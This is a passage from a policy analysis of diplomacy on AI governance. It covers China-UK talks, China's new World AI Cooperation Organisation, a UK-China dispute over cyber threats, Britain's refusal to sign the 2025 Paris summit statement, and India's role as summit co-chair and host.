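The Chinese press welcomed the declaration but was angry about the second day. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), published by the nationalist state newspaper Global Times, quoted the legal scholar Li Zonghui, who expected people to look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance. The same article called the Western approach "hypocritical" and cited another expert, Qin An, who accused the like-minded countries of following an American strategy to form a "small circle" against China.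 The science ministry's public response was milder and only corrected the record on Wu's attendance.

### Official talks with Britain, 2024 to mid-2026

AI returned to the agenda once wider relations between Britain and China had improved. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing in October 2024. Prime Minister Keir Starmer met Xi at the G20 summit the next month, the first meeting between the two countries' leaders since 2018, and the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, went to China in January 2025. AFP's *UK and China revive stalled talks during foreign ministers' meeting* (2025) described this as a major thaw.

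Some outsiders saw AI safety as a natural subject for the new contacts. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that Britain had served at Bletchley as a bridge between Washington and Beijing and could do more. He reported that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to stop humans losing control of AI. Singer suggested that Britain and China work on emergency preparedness, safety standards for releasing models, and ways to verify developers' safety tests. He also warned that technical exchanges could improve China's AI capabilities, so Britain would have to vet them.

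On 13 February 2025, Wang attended the 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue, the regular meeting of the two countries' foreign ministers, in London. CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025) reported that the two sides agreed to cooperate more on AI. The Paris summit had ended two days earlier, with China signing its statement and Britain declining to, but this disagreement evidently did not prevent them from agreeing in London. China's list of outcomes also included a visit by Britain's science and technology secretary, according to the China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*.

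China and Britain held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, chaired by Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office. Officials from China's planning, science, industry and internet authorities took part, as did officials from Britain's technology and trade departments and the Cabinet Office. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that both sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation" and agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance. It adds that they would carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and help developing countries build capacity.

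This is a modest result with a Chinese emphasis. The announcement mentions the "safe" development of AI but not frontier models or loss of control, and it describes no joint research, testing or emergency contacts. It is only China's account, so British officials may have raised these subjects even though it omits them.

There may have been a second round. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reported a dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first, with the same chairs and departments and nearly the same outcome. The report gives Jones a different job title, and the weekday it gives matches the 2026 date, which suggests a new meeting. But the details are so similar that it could be a late summary of the 2025 announcement, so a second round is probable at most.

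Starmer's visit to Beijing in January 2026, the first by a British prime minister in eight years, produced broader commitments. *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to build a "long-term consistent comprehensive strategic partnership" and to resume high-level talks on security. According to CGTN's *Beyond differences*, Xi suggested joint research and industrial applications in AI, biosciences and clean energy, whereas Britain's summit had focused on AI's dangers. UK Parliament's *Outcomes of the Prime Minister's Visit to China*, a letter to ministers, records ten signed agreements, including ones on organised crime, trade in services and product standards.

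Security disputes continued during the thaw. *Envoy calls for deeper sci-tech bonds with UK* (Xing, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Ambassador Zheng called for more exchanges on AI without "overstretching the concept of national security". On 8 May 2026 Britain summoned the Chinese ambassador after two men, Chi Leung Wai and Chung Biu Yuen, were convicted. It told the ambassador that it would not tolerate foreign states intimidating people in Britain, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026).

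Less than a month later Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor, was in Beijing for the next Strategic Dialogue. She named AI as a field for deeper cooperation, according to *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Wang's reported remarks do not mention AI. He asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly and to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way".

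China's official media described Britain warmly in this period. CGTN (2026) wrote of "robust economic ties" despite "political headwinds" when Starmer visited, and China Daily's *Strategic dialogue conducive to keeping Sino-UK ties on right track of progress* (2026) credited his government with "substantive steps". The tone of the coverage had changed much more than British AI policy had. It seems to have followed the general state of relations, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing thought of British proposals on AI. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July, the foreign ministry said it looked to expand exchanges and cooperation and that China's policy towards Britain was consistent (Global Times, *China's policy and position on developing China-UK relations are consistent*, 2026).

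### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

During these talks, China was putting more senior people and more effort into its own forums. It sponsored a UN resolution on AI capacity building in 2024, and it co-chairs a group of friendly governments at the UN with Zambia. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports more than 120 representatives at the group's May 2026 meeting, which Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice-minister of science, attended.

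The most ambitious of these projects is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance on AI, and names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Venezuela and ten African countries.

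More countries joined within weeks. Representatives of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards project in China, counts eight additions to the original 29, for a total of 37. Most of the 37 are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few in Europe. The organisation was still settling its leadership and governance at that point, so its membership is better evidence of which countries want good relations with China on AI than of what the organisation will do. Many states also have to ratify an agreement of this kind at home after signing it.

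The organisation puts parts of the 2023 initiative into practice. Its agreement repeats the initiative's "people-centered" principle and its formula of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". But in the initiative China had supported talks on a new institution within the UN, and the organisation it has founded is independent of the UN, though committed to the purposes of the UN Charter.

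Its appeal to developing countries is mostly practical. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported that the signing came shortly before Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, where Beijing was offering developing countries training and infrastructure and seeking more influence over AI governance. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. A British text about keeping humans in control of AI offers much less to governments with that priority.

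Members of the Shanghai organisation can still sign British-written texts. Brazil and Indonesia had both signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the organisation gives its members another forum, and it has a permanent home, which the British summit series has lacked.

### The Xi-Burnham call and the cyber dispute

Burnham and Xi spoke by telephone on 8 September 2026, their first publicly known conversation since Burnham took office. Burnham had asked for the call, according to the Chinese summary cited in the Reuters report *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026). Burnham's office said he raised domestic security, Russia's war in Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. Xi talked about trade, science and education, and asked Britain to protect the rights of Chinese investors.

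Xinhua's *Xi holds phone talks with British PM* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two governments to coordinate more closely in the UN, the World Trade Organization and the G20, which Britain was about to chair. The article does not mention AI. Xi's request was a routine courtesy, since Britain had not yet proposed the Manchester Compact, but it shows that Beijing was willing to work with Britain in the G20, where the Compact is now due to be negotiated.

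Relations over AI got worse eight weeks later. On 3 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that defends against cyberattacks, published its annual report. In it, the centre told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The NCSC also thought it "highly likely" that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028.

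The first Chinese reply came that evening from Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect of the cybersecurity company Antiy. He told Global Times that the report was grandstanding and that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), the article that quoted him, also cited a Financial Times report that the American company Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

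Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied officially on 4 November. She said Britain had made a speculative accusation without evidence, had long politicised cybersecurity and was using old hacking claims as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. According to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026), she called this putting "new wine" into an "old bottle". She said the accusation would harm trust between the two countries and damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, and that governments should write new rules on AI-related cyber risks at the UN.

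Mao had a point about speculation, because a forecast for 2028 is not evidence that an attack has happened. But the NCSC also described current Chinese hacking as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing Britain. Outsiders can't fully check the basis for either claim. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a separate NCSC assessment of threats up to 2028, says its judgements draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources.

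The official translations differ on what kind of credibility is at stake. Global Times uses "AI safety governance", while Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) uses "AI security governance". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A British official might regard a warning about Chinese hackers as a security matter, separate from cooperation on the safety of AI models. That separation is harder to make in Chinese, and Mao explicitly connected the two.

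Her statement was limited, however. Neither published account reports that she cancelled talks, announced a countermeasure or ruled out a British-led agreement. She wanted UN rules on cyber risks that arise from AI, a narrower subject than AI as a whole. China had also signed a text outside the UN at Bletchley, so its preference for the UN has not been absolute. Still, China's foreign ministry had publicly questioned whether Britain was a credible partner on the subject less than four weeks before Britain proposed the Compact.

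### The ministries and the scientists

China's foreign ministry, science ministry and scientists have each dealt with Britain on AI in different ways. The science ministry led at Bletchley and spoke mainly of exchange and cooperation. Since 2025, the foreign ministry's arms control department has led the talks with London, with the science ministry among several other participants. Sun Xiaobo, who co-chaired those talks, has since become the foreign ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). As a result, Britain now discusses AI with officials who also handle disputes over security and sovereignty.

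The two ministries follow the same policy. Wu based his speech on an initiative that Xi had announced, and he made the same requests on equal rights and developing countries that Chinese diplomats make. The ministries differ in tone and responsibilities. The foreign ministry has to answer British accusations at press conferences, and the science ministry usually does not.

Chinese scientists have gone much further than either ministry on the risks of frontier AI. Shortly before Bletchley, Chinese and Western researchers met at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire. The conveners included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Concordia AI reports that the researchers warned in a statement of a possible existential risk "in the coming decades". Their proposals were more demanding than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. They wanted governments to register the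 most capable models, require third-party audits and set red lines beyond which a system would be shut down. They also asked leading developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance.

Some scholars who make such arguments are close to the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who co-wrote an article with similar proposals that October, sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Drexel suspected that the Chinese co-authors had cleared the article with officials, since they do not usually welcome public demands. He thought it might reflect real concern in government, or an attempt to gain time for China's own AI development. In either case, the scientists' proposals show what Chinese experts can say in public, but Beijing would not necessarily sign an agreement that included them.

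Chinese experts also tend to be warmer towards Britain than the foreign ministry is. Liu, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, met Cooper there and then wrote in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (2026) that British strengths in science, law and governance could help shape the rules for AI. In January 2026 Peking University and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, spent two days discussing ransomware and other cybercrime, according to Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026). The two governments were arguing in public about much the same subject ten months later.

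Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now speaks as a scholar, shared the scientists' interest in safety but repeated the foreign ministry's complaint about Western restrictions. In a speech at an event alongside the Paris summit, she called for cooperation on AI safety to rise above geopolitics and said that some countries were trying to shut down "collaborative platforms" (Fu 2025, *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*).

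### Channel to the West or part of the American camp

China may be interested in Britain as a channel to the West, and above all to Washington. The timing gives this explanation some support. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on Chinese-American cooperation, notes that the United States and China held no official AI talks for about two years after those of May 2024. Britain's dialogue in Beijing took place in the middle of that gap. China had also come to Bletchley two weeks after the new chip controls, although they had given it an easy excuse not to attend.

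But the idea of Britain as a bridge comes mainly from Western analysts such as Singer. In the official Chinese accounts of these meetings, Xi and Wang describe Britain as a trading partner, a scientific power and a permanent member of the UN Security Council. China also needs a go-between less now. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that, after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments had agreed to talk directly. Chinese contacts with Britain continued after that, which suggests that they had other purposes, including trade.

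The other explanation is that China regards Britain as part of the American camp. Qin said so openly in 2023, and Britain's behaviour on the second day at Bletchley gave him grounds. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's 2026 warning also followed an alert on AI and cyberattacks from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Mao accused Britain of wanting to hold back Chinese AI, a charge Beijing more often makes against Washington.

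Chinese officials have been more careful than the commentators. In the published accounts, Mao blamed Britain for its own actions and did not mention the United States. China's talks with Britain do not prove that it considers Britain independent, because it has also agreed to talk to the United States. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can be a useful contact because it is close to Washington.

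China's level of effort is more informative than either label. It sent a director-general to co-chair its AI dialogue with Britain, but sent its foreign minister to sign the agreement on the Shanghai organisation. Both events took place in China, so willingness to travel alone does not explain the difference in rank. Beijing seems to consider Britain worth talking to about AI, but not to depend on it.

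On this record, China could sign another British-written text, provided it is non-binding, gives foreigners no power to inspect Chinese models and leaves a role for the UN. China would probably also expect to take part in the whole negotiation. That would be easier to arrange at the G20 than it was at Bletchley, because China is a member and does not need a British invitation.

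## Britain's alignment with Washington and the Paris refusal of 2025

Commentators who place Britain in the American camp can cite the Paris summit of February 2025, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. China, India and most of the Southern governments represented at Bletchley signed it. If Britain was simply following Washington, governments wary of American influence have a reason to distrust a text drafted by Britain. Any objections Britain had of its own would indicate what it would put in such a text.

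### What the Paris statement contained and who signed it

France held the summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. In the statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories said they wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable and improve its effects on work. They announced a platform to support public-interest AI, including projects on data, computing power and training. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy alongside the work of the G7 and the OECD.

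The statement that Britain turned down had one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories called Bletchley and Seoul "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". They left out most of what Britain's own summit at Bletchley had been about, and did not mention frontier AI, loss of human control or national security.

The Canadian list has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Nineteen of the countries belong to the Global South if China and Singapore count.

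| Region | Southern signatories in Paris that had signed at Bletchley | Southern signatories in Paris that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, India, Indonesia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Thailand |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile | Mexico, Uruguay |

Twelve Southern signatories backed the Bletchley declaration. France attracted more in Paris, and also won over South Africa and the African Union's executive body, but the Southern share of signatories fell from 43% to 33% because all 27 EU members signed. No Caribbean or Pacific island state signed at either summit.

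Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Besides Britain and the United States, four countries from that process are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. As with Brazil in Seoul, their absence does not prove that they refused. The French presidency said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit.

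Britain also sent a less senior delegation than several other governments. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended for India, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing for China and Vice President JD Vance for the United States. Keir Starmer sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to Paris instead of going himself.

### The reasons Britain and the United States gave

A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But Britain objected that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security".

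Ministers kept to this explanation for months. Kyle told the Commons the next day that national security had "prevented us from signing the overall agreement" (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2025). Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated both objections in a written parliamentary answer two weeks later, and Twycross (2025), another minister, used almost the same words in a letter that July. On the day of the refusal, the minister for AI had been vaguer, citing "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

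The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons for refusing. The best guide to them is Vance's speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He also said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He criticised European rules on online content and data protection, and said Washington would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

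Vance also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments, with Zhang sitting a few yards away. He said such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

Washington may have made more specific demands. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that it had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement omits existential risk but mentions the other two, so if the report was accurate, the organisers met one of the three American conditions.

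### Whether London followed Washington

Britain publicly complained that the text was too vague about global governance, whereas Vance complained that governments were already regulating too much. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had declined "apparently for contrary reasons". Clearer plans for global governance might have satisfied Britain, but would probably have made the statement even less acceptable to Washington.

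Britain's conduct at the summit also suggests that it was not copying the American position. Kyle told MPs that Britain had joined a coalition for sustainable AI and a network studying AI's effects on work, and had signed statements on cybersecurity and on AI and gender. A government that simply wanted to match Washington would hardly have signed up to work on sustainability and gender, since the Americans reportedly wanted sustainability kept out of the text.

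But the British objections don't fully explain the refusal. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain drafted, also has little practical detail on global governance, and governments often sign non-binding statements that they consider incomplete. Britain could have signed and published its reservations. Its desire for good relations with the new Trump administration may have been decisive. The BBC noted that Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and that Britain was not expected to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". An essay in the online magazine The Geopolitics presents the decision as Britain following the United States in pursuit of an economic deal centred on AI.

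Downing Street denied this. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson said, and according to another statement the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". The denials are weak evidence, since a government is unlikely to admit to following another. The second is also a little hard to believe, because Vance had just explained his views to the whole summit.

The timing also leaves open whether Britain followed Washington's lead. EU governments had voted to endorse the statement by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The text was therefore circulating days before Vance spoke, so Britain had time both to form its own view and to learn Washington's.

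Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, all signed the Paris declaration, as did Japan and South Korea. Each of these close American allies also had reasons to avoid annoying Trump, so alliance with Washington did not force Britain to refuse.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, thought Britain refused to sign both because of its strategic alignment with the United States and because of a preference it already held (the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*). This is the most plausible explanation. The declaration did leave out security, as Britain complained, but Britain would probably have signed anyway if the United States had.

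### The reaction of the governments that signed

The signatory governments said very little in public about the British refusal. No Southern government is on record criticising it, and neither China nor India appears to have commented. The press in those countries mostly just reported it. The Indian news site ThePrint noted that "two big names" had refused. A report by the Emirati state news agency, published in Aletihad as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), called the United States and Britain "notable absentees". China Daily (2025) led with the roughly 60 countries that had signed, "including China".

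Given this silence, any claim that the refusal lost Britain support in the Global South is speculation. The silence doesn't show that these governments approved either, because governments seldom criticise one another for declining a voluntary statement, and the American refusal drew more attention. Beijing went ahead with the London talks two days later.

The strongest criticism came from within Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The refusal may also make it more awkward for Britain to ask other countries to sign an imperfect text for the sake of consensus, since it refused to sign one itself in Paris.

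### Agreements with the United States since Paris

Later in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The new name suited Washington, where "safety" had become an unwelcome word, but it also matched Britain's complaint that the Paris text neglected security. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* says the refusal was widely seen as something of a reversal, because the governing Labour Party had earlier planned to regulate AI. Twycross was still promising AI legislation in July, though she wrote that it would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

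In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement. The text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding*, is worded as a political understanding, not a treaty. In its AI section the two governments say they "intend to collaborate closely" on building infrastructure. They also plan joint research programmes between their science agencies and shared work on evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do. The evaluation work matters most for Britain's diplomacy, because China has twice stayed out of agreements on testing frontier models. The more closely British testers work with American ones, the harder it will be for Britain to present its institute to Beijing as a neutral examiner.

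Britain then joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories at the group's launch in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 there were 25. The American government said at the start that the group was "not about isolating others", according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune.

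In June 2026 Washington gathered 35 signatures for a separate document on AI opportunity, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, private investment and wider access to computing power, and will explore jointly exporting "our AI stack", meaning the full set of chips, networks and models. They do not mention AI safety or human control. The published text does not list the signatories, but Britain was probably one of them, because Reuters reported that they included members of Pax Silica.

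The most recent step came on 22 September 2026, when Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. He gave no further detail, according to *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026). In the same speech, Burnham promised to seek a single set of global AI principles and standards through the G20. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. The two governments evidently still disagreed on that question despite the new partnership.

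### Washington's warning and China's reply

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to its report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, Washington was preparing to exclude countries that also joined China's new AI organisation. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", officials wrote. They described the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

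Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both groups. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when or whether Washington would send it, and the State Department declined to comment. The draft is therefore evidence of what American officials were considering, not of a rule in force.

Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied on 19 August that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI and that all countries had "the right to choose their cooperation partners", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). A harsher article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), quoted observers who called the American policy a "futile geopolitical gamble". Lin's principle is likely to appeal to governments that want to deal with both powers, and it suits China, whose organisation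 would lose members if the American pressure worked. Xinhua's account of Lin's answer does not mention Britain.

The warning could still affect a British agreement. American officials did not name China in the draft, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the phrase about duplicative initiatives is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China. Pax Silica concerns supply chains and the Manchester Compact concerns human control of AI, so the two need not conflict. But a government that values its place in the American group might want to know Washington's opinion of the Compact before signing it.

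### The "middle powers" plan and other signs of distance

Britain has also tried to depend less on the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, set out a plan for "middle powers" to work together on AI. She named France, Germany and Canada, all of which had signed the statement that Britain refused to sign in Paris. She named no Southern state. The omission is noticeable because India had used the same term for itself and others at its own summit two months earlier.

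Britain has followed up the plan by issuing a joint statement with Germany on the safety and security of advanced AI. In remarks published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, Kendall called the two countries "natural partners" with closely aligned security interests. In June Britain agreed a technology partnership with Japan (["The World and Japan" Database's *Japan-UK Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026)]), which builds on earlier agreements on cybersecurity, semiconductors and economic security.

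 The governments say in the text, which "The World and Japan" Database reproduces, that their relationship "has reached an all-time high".

These partners are American allies, so the agreements spread Britain's risks without taking it out of the Western alliance. An American export-control order that June showed why Britain might want to spread them. According to Brookings, the order required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, British as well as Kenyan, from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

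The G7's response could, however, separate Britain from most Southern countries. That month, its leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If Britain gained access and most Southern countries did not, Britain would be asking them to accept rules for systems they could not use.

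### An American ally as drafter

Some people argue that closeness to Washington disqualifies Britain from drafting a global agreement, because other governments cannot tell whether a clause in a British text reflects British or American views. The concern is reasonable given the Paris refusal, but there is little evidence that Southern governments act on it.

Some of these states also work with Washington. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan has since signed, as Brookings notes. They could hardly reject a British draft just because Britain belongs to the same group. Britain was also a close American ally when Brazil and Indonesia, which have since joined China's organisation, signed the Bletchley Declaration.

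France is also an American ally, yet 19 Southern governments signed the statement from its summit, which included language on access, capacity building and the UN. These governments therefore seem to care more about what a text contains than about its drafter's alliances. China is the most likely exception, because it has a direct dispute with Britain over cyberattacks and objects to American-led groups.

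The opposite argument is that only a trusted ally could persuade the United States to sign. An agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without the country where most of the leading developers are based, and Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that any international cooperation "realistically needs US buy-in". Britain obtained American signatures at Bletchley and in Seoul, but that was under Joe Biden, whose administration was more interested in global cooperation on AI than Trump's has been.

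The record under Trump gives this argument less support. France could not get an American signature in 2025, whereas India, which is not a treaty ally, got one in 2026. Being a trusted ally is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting Washington to sign. Britain's contacts may help it learn early what Washington would accept, which is useful in drafting, but Trump's speech at the UN suggests that these contacts have not changed American policy on global rules.

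Britain's harder problem is that Washington and the Southern governments want different things from an agreement. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the United States would more readily accept one limited to the security of the most advanced models. Such a text would fit the objections Britain raised in Paris, but it would leave out most of what the Southern signatories obtained there. Britain could add passages on access and training, since India's experience suggests that Washington will tolerate some language on development. References to the UN may be more difficult, because Washington reportedly wanted them removed in 2025, and China and many Southern governments would want them included.

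## India as signatory, co-chair and host

India has had more roles in the AI summits than any other government in the Global South. It signed the Bletchley Declaration as a guest, co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi. Britain, China and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

### Rajeev Chandrasekhar at Bletchley Park

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and IT, represented India at Bletchley. He told the summit that India looked at AI through "a prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability", according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation for 10 or 15 years, which had led to toxicity, misinformation and the "weaponisation" of social media. He wanted platforms and innovators to be accountable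 for harm to users, whether from AI or the wider internet.

Chandrasekhar's main examples of harm were deepfakes and disinformation reaching more than 800 million Indian internet users. Britain had kept both subjects off the summit's agenda, but India endorsed the declaration anyway. IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, summarised the declaration as a call to align AI with human intentions and explore the technology's full potential.

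Chandrasekhar said Prime Minister Narendra Modi had argued for years that a coalition of nations, not just one or two countries, should guide technology. In a meeting with the Dutch digital minister, Chandrasekhar called more specifically for a consensus "among democratic nations" on the dos and don'ts of AI, and for an institutional framework to set guardrails for platforms. India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023) reported these remarks. Taken literally, a consensus among democratic nations would have excluded China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

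On the second day Chandrasekhar attended round tables for ministers, but India was not in the smaller group that agreed on testing frontier models and later adopted the first Seoul text.

*Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit* (Das, 2023), in the Indian newspaper Mint, reports that Chandrasekhar said after returning to India that people should not demonise AI. This is compatible with his speech at Bletchley, since he wanted companies to be accountable for harm to their users but had not asked anyone to slow AI development.

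### Taking the discussion to New Delhi

India was already chairing the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments, founded in 2020, that includes Britain but not China. At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar invited every country present to the partnership's meeting in New Delhi that December. Das reported that India, as chair, would use the meeting to build on the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written, and on the points about regulation that Chandrasekhar had presented in Britain.

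India co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and signed its statement. It is unclear how France and India divided the drafting, so India's influence on the text is hard to measure. But some of its themes, including wider access to AI and lower energy use, came up again at the New Delhi summit a year later.

Modi also proposed a global agreement on AI, a year before Andy Burnham did. He told the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 that the world needed "a global compact on AI", according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the G20 Summit Session 3*. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* noted that the Trump administration strongly opposed any international oversight of AI. Modi's proposal is similar to the Manchester Compact, whose four "guardrails" the UK Prime Minister's Office has published.

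| Subject | Modi's proposal, November 2025 | Burnham's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Effective human oversight", with people responsible for decisions | AI "does what we want", and people can step in when it goes wrong |
| Disclosure | Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly |
| Outside checks | Systems that affect life, security or public trust should be "auditable" | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
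| Misuse | Strict prohibitions on AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism | AI kept away from "bad actors" |
| Access | Equitable access and open-source technology, elsewhere in the same speech | No equivalent |

The main difference is in the last row. Modi began that part of his speech by complaining that technology and its benefits were becoming concentrated "in a few hands". His remedies included open-source models. Burnham's guardrails deal with risk, although he separately offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

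### The AI Impact Summit

India's summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, written by Singh for the think tank Carnegie India, explains that the organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras", or themes: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, called "chakras", dealt with human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good.

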